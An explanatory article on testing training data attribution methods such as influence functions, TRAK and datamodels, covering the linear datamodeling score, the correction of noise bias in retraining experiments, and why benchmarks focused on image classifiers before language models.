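# Testing training data attribution on language models: what image benchmarks established and what language results exist

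## What does a data attribution method claim, and how can the claim be tested?

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training set contributed to something the model does. A machine learning model, such as a language model or an image classifier, is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running the model on many examples and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions are poor. The finished model consists only of the parameters, with no record of which documents or pictures led to a given answer. Attribution methods try to recover that link, and researchers and engineers use them to find mislabelled data, study memorisation, trace unwanted behaviour to its source and choose better training sets.

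Influence functions date from the 1970s in statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning, framing the problem as a counterfactual question about how a prediction would change if a particular training point had been missing. Most later methods have kept that framing, so anyone with enough computing power can test their claims by removing the data, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. For a large language model, retraining takes about as much computation as the original training, so researchers have run the strictest tests mostly on small models, and for years mostly on image classifiers. Good results in those tests don't establish whether a method also works on language.

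### Queries, outputs and scores

Attribution starts from a query, which is the test input, output or behaviour that someone wants to trace to its causes in the training data. For an image classifier, the query is usually one photograph with its correct label. For a language model, it may be a sentence the model wrote, a factual question with its answer, or a set of test questions taken together.

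Data attribution needs a single number measured on each query. The model output function, written $f(q;\theta)$ for a query $q$ and parameters $\theta$, produces this number. It can be the loss on the query or the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used the gap between the raw score of the correct class and the highest raw score of any wrong one. They decided against recording only whether the classifier was right, because that discards the model's confidence and suits linear regression badly. For text, where an answer runs over several tokens (words or pieces of words), Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treated each predicted token as a small classification problem and added up the log-odds. The choice of output matters when reading any result,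 because a method that accurately predicts the loss on a sentence may not predict whether the model will write that sentence.

An attribution score is the number that a method gives to one training example for one query. As Park and colleagues define it, a method is simply a function that takes a query and returns one such number for every example in the training set. That definition leaves "importance" vague. The leave-one-out effect makes it precise: it is the change in the model output when one training example is removed and the model is retrained,

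$$f(q;\theta_{-z})-f(q;\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters obtained without example $z$. If the loss on the query goes from 2.0 to 2.1 once $z$ is gone, the effect is 0.1 and the example was helpful. For an output such as log-odds, where higher is better, Park and colleagues reverse the subtraction so that a positive score still marks a helpful example. Signs therefore differ between papers.

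One document among millions seldom changes a model much, and people who use attribution usually care about groups. In principle, the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles groups exactly by averaging an example's contribution over every possible subset of the data, but this takes $2^n$ training runs for $n$ examples. Practical methods instead approximate the effect of leaving out one example, then assume that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the single effects, as described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library of the same name. A typical method therefore rests on two claims, either of which can be false on its own. The first is that it estimates the effects of individual examples accurately, and the second is that those effects roughly add up.

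### The influence function

The best-known way to estimate a leave-one-out effect without retraining is the influence function:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta f(q;\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters and $L(z;\hat\theta)$ is the loss on training example $z$. The gradient of a quantity, written $\nabla_\theta$, lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the quantity changes as that parameter changes.

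The factor on the right, the training gradient, describes how the example pulls on the parameters. Examples that the model already predicts well have small gradients, while outliers have large ones. The factor in the middle is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang explain it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same pull from $z$ moves the parameters further in a direction where the loss on the other examples barely changes than in one where many of those examples hold the parameters in place. The factor on the left, the query gradient, converts this movement into a change in the number measured on the query.

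The derivation is short. Give example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. Provided that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training has reached that point, the minimum moves at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. Removing the example altogether amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying by the query gradient then gives

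$$f(q;\theta_{-z})-f(q;\hat\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{n}\,I(z,q).$$

Koh and Liang checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a logistic regression model, which satisfies the convexity condition, and chose a test digit it classified wrongly. They then took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that digit and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They ran a similar check on a small neural network with the 100 most influential images, but continued training from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

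Neural networks break both conditions of the derivation, because their loss is not convex and engineers often stop training before it reaches any minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the estimates are sensitive to model size and training settings. They also cite a 2022 analysis in which Bae and colleagues found that in deep networks the formula approximates a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect, closer to what would happen if the model had to keep its other predictions near their present values. A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, so every usable version of the method replaces $H$ with something easier to compute. Deng and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the result still approximates leave-one-out retraining after these replacements. This is a good reason to test the scores by experiment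 and to put little weight on their derivation.

### Families of methods

The methods that need the least compute leave out the Hessian. Gradient similarity takes the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient, sometimes after scaling both to unit length, so an example scores highly if a training step on it would also reduce the loss on the query. TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) adds up these products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), weighting each by the learning rate at that point. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *dattri*, a benchmark and software library, that leaving out the Hessian is equivalent to assuming that the curvature is the same in all directions.

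Influence functions with approximate curvature keep the middle factor, the inverse curvature, but simplify it. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients passed back through it. It then corrects the size of this estimate along the main directions. A damping term keeps the inverse stable where the loss is nearly flat.

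TRAK replaces a neural network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that it can use a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It compresses the gradients with a random matrix before applying the formula, then averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. TrackStar, a later, related method built for pretraining-scale data, also compresses gradients, but it rescales them and gives every example's gradient the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

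Trajectory methods follow an example's effect through training, so they don't need to assume that training has converged. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments, treats curvature and gradients as constant within each, and carries the example's effect from one segment to the next. MAGIC differentiates through the entire run. Quirke and colleagues advise practitioners to come as close to this full calculation as their time and hardware allow. However, the full calculation requires access to the training run, and most published models come only as a final checkpoint.

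Datamodels instead learn the scores from retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the data, recorded the output on each query, and fitted a linear regression whose inputs indicate only which examples were present. The fitted coefficients are the scores. This took 300,000 models for the half-sized subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, so Park and colleagues treat datamodels as a kind of oracle that is accurate but usually requires too much computation to use.

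Two further techniques serve as baselines, and neither estimates a counterfactual. BM25 is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It doesn't use the model, so it returns the same ranking for any two models trained on the same corpus. Representation similarity ranks training examples by how close their internal activations are to those of the query. This ranking depends on the model, but not on how any example changed the model during training. A gradient method that takes thousands of times more compute than either baseline should at least outperform both, so the comparison is worth making every time.

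### Checking one example at a time

Reading the training examples that an attribution method ranks highest is, according to Park and colleagues, a sensible sanity check but a subjective and unreliable one. A training sentence that resembles the query looks like a convincing cause whether or not removing it would change anything.

Leave-one-out correlation uses retraining instead of the reader's judgement to test attributions. The experimenter removes one training example, retrains the model, and measures the change in output, then repeats this for many examples and computes the correlation between the measured and predicted changes. This directly tests the first claim, about individual examples, and where the measurement works, no other test is quite as clear.

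In large networks the measurement often does not work. Removing one example has a tiny effect, and the starting parameters and the order of the data vary with the random seed, so the difference between two runs may have little to do with the missing example. In the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, none of the nine algorithms in dattri did better than random on leave-one-out correlation for non-linear models, although several did well on linear ones. TRAK did much better than random on non-linear models when the experimenters removed many examples at once. The poor leave-one-out results therefore seem to be due at least as much to the weak signal as to the quality of the methods.

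Averaging over many seeds recovers the signal but requires many more training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such an experiment on language. The experimenters took 1,024 training sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and picked 50 for removal before computing any scores, so that the test would cover ordinary examples as well as highly ranked ones. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models with one sequence missing, using the same starting parameters and data order for every run within a seed. Measuring the effects of these 50 short texts took 2,550 training runs.

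### Predicting retraining on random subsets

A larger intervention gives a larger signal. Park and colleagues built their test on this idea in 2023, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as the standard metric of the field. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size. The removal fraction is the share of the data that each subset leaves out. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the query. Separately, predict each output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau(q)_i$ of the examples that the subset contains. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between the two lists:

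$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau(q)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\theta(S_j)$ are the parameters after training on $S_j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. A score of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and a score near 0 means its order was no better than chance. Experimenters report the average score over many queries. In the formal definition by Vary and colleagues, the output is an expected value over training randomness, estimated in practice by averaging over several seeds.

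For example, suppose there are four training examples with scores 3, 1, −1 and 2. The experimenter retrains once on each of the six possible pairs, so the removal fraction is one half.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Rank | Retrained output | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 4 | 5 | 1.9 | 6 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| {1,4} | 5 | 6 | 1.7 | 5 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
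| {2,4} | 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| {3,4} | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 4. With six subsets and no ties, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 4}{6\,(6^2-1)}=1-\frac{24}{210}\approx 0.886.$$

The method ranked {1,4} above {1,2} and {2,4} above {1,3}, but retraining showed the reverse in both cases. Predicting 5 where the true output was 1.7 did not lower its LDS, and multiplying all four scores by ten would leave the LDS at 0.886. The LDS therefore does not measure the size of an effect, so a method with a high LDS may still be badly wrong about how much the loss would rise if a publisher withdrew its books.

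The LDS also tests both claims at once, since it evaluates sums. Additivity holds well in some settings. The linear datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues predicted average outputs on new random subsets of CIFAR-10 with a correlation above 0.99. But additivity can fail, for example when two documents state the same fact. Removing either one changes almost nothing because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero. Removing both deletes the fact from the training data, and the sum of the two effects cannot predict the result. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a formal case of this kind with six subsets, four with an outcome of one and two with an outcome of zero. A model that predicts the outcomes directly ranks the subsets perfectly, but an evaluation of the additive scores alone cannot detect this advantage. A low LDS may therefore mean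 that the scores are poor, or that the training examples interact in ways no additive score could capture.

A random half of CIFAR-10 leaves out 25,000 images, so a method scores well on the test by getting the total of many small contributions right. But someone who wants to know which five documents caused an answer cares about the top of the ranking. Experimenters can test that part directly by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Ilyas and colleagues did this with datamodels and found that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4 per cent of the total) could make the classifier wrong. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the same procedure to text, removing the top 20, 50 and 100 training samples for each of four queries. Targeted removal needs few retrained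 models per query, but a new set for every query, whereas an LDS experiment can reuse one pool of retrained models for all queries and methods. Deng and colleagues report that this pool usually contains tens to hundreds of models, although training noise can increase the number needed.

### Retrieving known sources

When retraining is impractical, experimenters can instead test a method on queries whose sources are already known. They mark the training documents that express each fact in a set, then check how high the method ranks those documents. The usual measures come from search engines. Recall at $k$ is the share of queries for which a correct document appears in the first $k$ results, or in some versions the share of marked documents that appear there. Mean reciprocal rank averages, over all queries, one divided by the position of the first correct document, so a first hit in fourth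 place counts as 0.25. *Bergson* includes a test of this kind, with a generator of synthetic facts, for models too large to retrain many times.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts the LDS, which tests whether scores predict the outputs of retrained models, with retrieval tests, which check whether known supporting examples rank first. The two agree only if the documents that state a fact are also the ones that taught it to the model. That assumption is reasonable but sometimes wrong, because the model may have already known most of what it needed, or learned it from documents that mention the fact only in passing. Park and colleagues separate fact tracing, which finds text that supports what the model wrote, from behaviour tracing, which finds the data that made the model write it. A search engine can trace facts without any access to the model, and BM25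 beat TRAK on the benchmark they used. Retrieval tests are most informative when the experimenter has planted the facts and knows that no other document could have supplied them.

They also cover only some of what language models do. A paragraph of open-ended prose mixes facts, style and structure, and for most such paragraphs nobody could mark a particular document as the right answer.

### Usefulness in a task

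The remaining approach is to test whether the scores help with a practical task. In noisy-label detection, the experimenter flips the labels of some training examples and ranks all examples by self-influence, which is an example's estimated effect on the model's prediction for that same example. Mislabelled examples tend to rank highly because no other examples support their labels. In data selection, the experimenter trains a model on the best-scoring examples, or on all but the worst-scoring ones, and compares it with a model trained on a random or differently filtered set.

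Such tests take comparatively little compute, often only a handful of training runs, and they address the question a practitioner is most likely to ask. However, they are only indirect evidence about attribution. Noisy-label detection uses only the effect of each example on itself, so a method could pass without being able to estimate how one example affects the prediction for another. Data selection depends on the validation set that defines "better", and it can succeed for reasons unrelated to causal accuracy. For example, a score that only recognises badly written text may improve a training set without predicting the effect of any single removal. Deng and colleagues left data selection out of the dattri benchmark because an earlier study had found it problematic as a test. Most experimenters also cannot pretrain a large language model on the selected data, so they fine-tune an existing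 one or continue its training for a while. Deng and colleagues caution in their survey that gains under such light training may not carry over to a full run.

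## How many training runs does a reliable score need?

Computing an LDS takes $M\times R$ training runs, where $M$ is the number of random subsets and $R$ is the number of seeds used to retrain on each subset. Park and colleagues, whose protocol most later work follows, drew 100 subsets and trained five models on each, for a total of 500 models per dataset. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SOURCE, also used 100 subsets, with 100 seeds for small regression problems, 20 for CIFAR-10, and only 5 for text classification and language modelling. Bae, Lin and colleagues used as many seeds as their compute allowed because several methods scored higher with more seeds.

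If a score rises with the computation used to measure it, scores from different papers are hard to compare. Vary and colleagues explain the rise and show how to correct for it. They separate three sources of error: randomness in retraining, randomness in the attribution method, and the small number of subsets. All three tend to bias the score towards zero, so averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove them.

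### Noise in the retrained models

Take a single query. Let $F(S)$ be the average output over infinitely many retrainings on subset $S$. One actual run gives $F(S)+\varepsilon$, where the training noise $\varepsilon$ depends on the seed and averages zero. With $R$ seeds, the experimenter observes

$$\bar f_R(S)=F(S)+\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_r .$$

Let $g(S)$ be the attribution method's prediction for the subset, which is the sum of its scores. The derivation uses Pearson's correlation, the ordinary linear kind, because it splits into a covariance and two variances. The noise has no connection with the predictions, so it leaves the covariance alone:

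$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,\bar f_R)=\mathrm{Cov}(g,F).$$

It does add to the variance of the outputs, although averaging over seeds shrinks the addition:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f_R)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance due to the choice of subset, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance due to the seed. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Writing $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ for the noise-to-signal ratio, and $\rho$ for the correlation without training noise, gives

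$$\rho_R=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,F)}{\sigma_g\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

This is the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 for measurement error in general. The number of subsets doesn't appear in it, so drawing more subsets while keeping five seeds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

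Vary and colleagues estimated the ratio $\lambda$ in three settings. Its median over queries was 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For language models fine-tuned from a fixed pretrained checkpoint, the median was 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia text. For CIFAR-10 and five seeds, the formula gives $1/\sqrt{1+3.43/5}=1/\sqrt{1.686}\approx0.77$. The table gives the same factor for other cases.

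| Model and data | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For a CIFAR-10 query with the median ratio, even a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.77 under the usual five-seed protocol. Getting within 5 per cent of the noise-free value would take 32 seeds per subset on CIFAR-10, compared with 4 on WikiText-2 and 2 on QNLI.

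The factor is the same for every method tested on the same query and the same retrained models, so it has little effect on how methods rank within one experiment, but it can substantially affect comparisons between experiments. If the noise ratio is about the same in both, the same method will score about 20 per cent higher on CIFAR-10 with the 20 seeds of Bae and colleagues than with the five seeds of Park and colleagues. The usual error bars don't account for this. Both groups compute 95 per cent intervals by bootstrap, resampling the subsets many times and recalculating the score. Every resample contains the same training noise, so the interval falls around the attenuated value.

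### Subtracting the noise

Training more seeds per subset would help, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets from which to estimate the correlation. Vary and colleagues prove a bound on the typical error of plain averaging. With the best split between seeds and subsets, the bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the total number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

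Their alternative is to measure the noise and subtract it. The experimenter trains at least two models on every subset and computes the variance of the outputs between seeds for each subset. Averaging these variances over all subsets gives an estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Subtracting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets then gives an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$. Dividing the covariance by the corrected standard deviation gives the noise-free correlation.

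Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43. With two seeds per subset, the averaged outputs have a variance of $1+1.715=2.715$, and the measured correlation is $0.50/\sqrt{2.715}\approx0.30$. The experimenter can estimate the 1.715 from the spread between the paired runs and subtract it, which returns the estimate to 0.50. Two seeds give a poor estimate of the noise on any one subset, but the method only needs the average over all subsets. The error of the corrected estimate falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight.

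On CIFAR-10, where the noise is largest, the two-seed correction removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds. Nobody can observe the noise-free score directly, so Vary and colleagues used a corrected estimate from held-out seeds as the reference. This weakens the comparison, because the reference and the estimate share a method.

A second test avoids that problem by predicting the score that five seeds would have given, which can be checked against ordinary five-seed scores from held-out runs. It uses the same calculation but puts the noise back in, multiplying the noise-free estimate by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. Researchers need this five-seed score to compare a new method with published results. Two seeds per subset matched the accuracy of plain five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings, depending on the dataset and the attribution method,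 and with 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer on WikiText-2. In all but one case, these ratios compare the number of runs needed to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

Another approach is to hold the seed fixed. The training code that Quirke and colleagues released can drop an example by setting its loss weight to zero, which leaves the data order and the make-up of every batch unchanged. Two runs then differ only in the data they learn from, as the derivation of the influence function assumes, but the result describes only one seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the proper target is the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They also find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. An LDS computed on average outputs cannot detect a change that leaves the mean the same,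 however many seeds are averaged.

### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores also vary from run to run. They depend on which trained model the method starts from, and often on other random choices, such as the projection matrix in TRAK or the sampled labels in EK-FAC. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK are inconsistent across seeds when only the order of the training data changes.

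The common remedy is an ensemble, in which the experimenter computes scores from several independently trained models and averages them. The arithmetic is the same as before. If $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in the attribution predictions, an ensemble of $E$ members loses a factor of about $\sqrt{1+c/E}$. Vary and colleagues estimate $c$ from the differences between members, in which the shared signal cancels out. They can then forecast the score of a large ensemble from a small one with $K$ members:

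$$\hat\rho_E=\hat\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}} .$$

For example, if $c=2$ and two members together score 0.30, the forecast for ten members is $0.30\times\sqrt{2/1.2}\approx0.39$. In their tests, forecasts from two members came within 0.008 of the measured score on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per member. Its scores were so noisy that the forecast needed five members.

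Correcting for training noise gives a fairer estimate of how good the user's existing scores are, because training noise affects only the measurement. Noise in the scores makes the scores themselves worse. A user who can train only one model will get single-model quality, whatever the forecast for ten. The forecast is useful for deciding whether a larger ensemble is worth training.

Ensembles can also be built with less compute. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, 2024) replaced independently trained models with two kinds of variant. One reuses a trained model with different units randomly switched off, and the other trains only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters. These variants cut training time by up to 80 per cent with similar accuracy, but retraining the models used to test the attributions takes as much compute as before.

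### Too few subsets

With a finite number of subsets, Spearman's correlation is biased even if there is no noise at all. The size of the bias depends on a second rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If $\rho_s$ is the true Spearman correlation, the average estimate from $M$ random subsets is off by

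$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho_s)}{M+1}.$$

For moderate positive correlations, $\tau$ is usually smaller than $\rho_s$, so the bias is downward. If the data are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, $\rho_s\approx0.48$ and $\tau\approx0.33$. In this case the bias is about $-0.004$ with 100 subsets, $-0.014$ with 32 and $-0.09$ with 4. For one query, this is small compared with the random error. With 100 subsets and no real relationship, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging over 2,000 queries removes much of the random error but none of the bias, and Vary and colleagues found that the bias then dominated.

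A formula published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 removes it:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho_s-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. Suppose six random subsets of a large training set gave the same ranks as the worked LDS example, where Spearman's correlation was 0.886. The two rankings agree on 13 of the 15 pairs, so $\hat\tau=11/15$, and the formula gives $(6.2-2.2)/4=1.0$, a perfect score even though the method put two pairs in the wrong order. The correction is therefore meant for averages over many queries. Even those averages contain some shared error, because each retrained model supplies the outputs for every query and its quirks affect them all.

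Vary and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 with scores from 100 TRAK models, using the score from all 300 subsets as the reference. The corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96. With 4 subsets, the corrected estimate's typical error was 3.2 per cent of the score. Each output in this test was an average over 40 seeds, so 4 subsets required 160 retrained models and 32 subsets required 1,280. They saw similar gains with five seeds, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

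The number of subsets needed doesn't have to grow with the training set, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) prove a similar result in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* for a different measure, the mean squared error of the predictions. The number of retrainings needed to estimate this error to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the size of the training set.

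They also show why a small error may not be enough. A company that pays people for their data in proportion to attribution scores could halve every score, and so halve its payments, while keeping the error below whatever threshold an outside checker had set. Halving the scores would not change an LDS at all. Their protocol instead checks whether the scores are close to the best that any additive method could achieve, which again takes a number of retrainings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theory treats training as deterministic once the seed is fixed, so a checker who cares about the average over seeds would need more runs.

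### Where the corrections rest on assumptions

The noise correction works on Pearson's correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman's. To convert one into the other, Vary and colleagues assume that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution across subsets, which gives

$$\rho_s=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_p}{2}\right).$$

They compared the two correlations in 220 settings, varying the dataset, the method and the numbers of seeds and ensemble members. The average discrepancy from what a normal distribution would produce stayed below 0.006 throughout. The fit was worst on WikiText-2. Averaging over more seeds brought the outputs closer to a normal distribution on CIFAR-10 but moved them further from one on WikiText-2. Averaging removes training noise, so the departure from normality on WikiText-2 probably comes from the effects of the data themselves. The resulting errors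 are small compared with the differences between most methods, but they could matter when two methods are nearly tied.

The proofs also assume independent seeds, but the WikiText-2 experiment used the same set of seeds for every subset. A seed that raises the output by the same amount on every subset leaves the correlation unchanged. These constant shifts were removed before the noise was estimated, but some dependence between subsets may remain.

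Very noisy queries can also make the corrected correlation explode, because subtracting a large noise estimate can leave a signal variance near zero or below. To prevent this, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance in their experiments. This safeguard leaves some attenuation uncorrected whenever $\lambda/R$ exceeds 3. With two seeds, that affects any query with a noise ratio above 6, a threshold less than twice the CIFAR-10 median.

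### What the runs add up to

To test these corrections, the authors needed far more retrained models than an ordinary evaluation uses. They have released the outputs as three banks:

| Bank | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Training runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

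That makes 28,000 runs, each on half of the training data, so the total computation was roughly that of 14,000 full runs. Anyone can now test a new attribution method on these models without retraining, as long as they use the same data and training settings and a removal fraction of one half.

The standard protocol's 500 runs are still the starting point for a new model or dataset. If the reductions measured on the banks carry over, two seeds and a correction would lower this to between 100 and 250. Fine-tuning a small model that many times takes modest compute. For example, each run of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on WikiText-2 takes fewer than 900 updates. Training from scratch takes more compute, but *LoRIF* trained 500 GPT-2 models this way on random halves of WikiText-103, which has about 119 million tokens in the version it used.

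They didn't attempt the same with the larger models they studied, OLMo3-7B and Apertus-70B, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used the developers' public checkpoints because they lacked the resources to retrain either model, even though they were attributing behaviour only to the fine-tuning data and not to the much larger pretraining data. A single computation of the training gradients took about 68 hours on one high-end GPU for the smaller model and at least 180 hours on two for the larger.

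Statistical corrections reduce the number of runs but not the compute each one takes. An optimistic plan for a large language model might use 32 subsets with two seeds each. Those 64 runs on half the data would take as much compute as 32 complete pretraining runs, when a developer normally does one. It is also unknown whether two seeds would be enough. Both language ratios come from fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained parameters, and Vary and colleagues report no ratio for a language model pretrained from scratch. Measuring that ratio would require repeated pretraining, though a small model would do for a first estimate.

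## Why was quantitative testing concentrated on image classification?

Small image classifiers train quickly, which makes them practical for tests that need hundreds of retrained models. This partly explains the concentration on images, which has weakened since 2023. The table lists the tasks on which seven papers compared predictions with retrained models. Besides the papers on influence functions, datamodels, TRAK, SOURCE and dattri, it covers *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, a critical study by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), and the paper by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) that introduced MAGIC.

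| Paper | Image tasks | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, 2017 | MNIST | None | None |
| Basu and colleagues, 2020 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | None | Iris (flower measurements) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2022 (datamodels) | CIFAR-10, FMoW (satellite images) | None | None |
| Park and colleagues, 2023 (TRAK) | CIFAR-2 (cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), CIFAR-10, ImageNet | BERT fine-tuned on 50,000 QNLI examples; mT5-small fine-tuned on short factual texts | CLIP, trained on captioned photographs |
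| Bae and colleagues, 2024 (SOURCE) | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, RotatedMNIST, PACS | BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, with at most 51,200 examples each; GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 | Two small regression datasets |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 (dattri) | MNIST, CIFAR-2 | NanoGPT trained on 3,921 samples of Shakespeare | Piano music |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025 (MAGIC) | CIFAR-10 | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text; Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions | None |

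None of these papers retrained a language model up to 2022. All those from 2023 onward did, and two of the three tasks in the 2025 MAGIC paper were language tasks. However, the language models were small, and nearly all the experiments fine-tuned an existing model. Only the Shakespeare model, with 10.7 million parameters, seems to have been trained from scratch. Gemma-2B was the largest, with about two billion parameters, but Ilyas and Engstrom trained only small matrices added to it. None of the seven papers used retraining to test whether a method can trace a language model's behaviour to its pretraining data.

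### How the image benchmarks formed

Koh and Liang used a neural network with only 2,616 parameters and trained it on a tenth of MNIST because, as they explain in a footnote, retraining it repeatedly took a lot of computing time. The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, but the predicted changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. Their case studies included hospital records and spam email, but they ran a leave-one-out check only on the image data.

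Basu and colleagues tested whether that result would hold in larger networks. They began with Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so errors could not come from approximating the curvature. With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

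They then tested standard image architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss, selected the 40 training images predicted to influence it most, and measured the effect of removing each one. On MNIST with weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.87 for a network of about 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for LeNet, which has 44,000, and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for an image with median loss. Dropping weight decay raised the correlation for ResNet-18 on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image from 0.42 to 0.69, whereas on Iris it had lowered the correlation.

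The accuracy of the predictions also depended on which training examples were tested. On the small MNIST network, predictions were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence. Scores in the second group varied little, and examples with nearly equal effects are hard for any method to rank.

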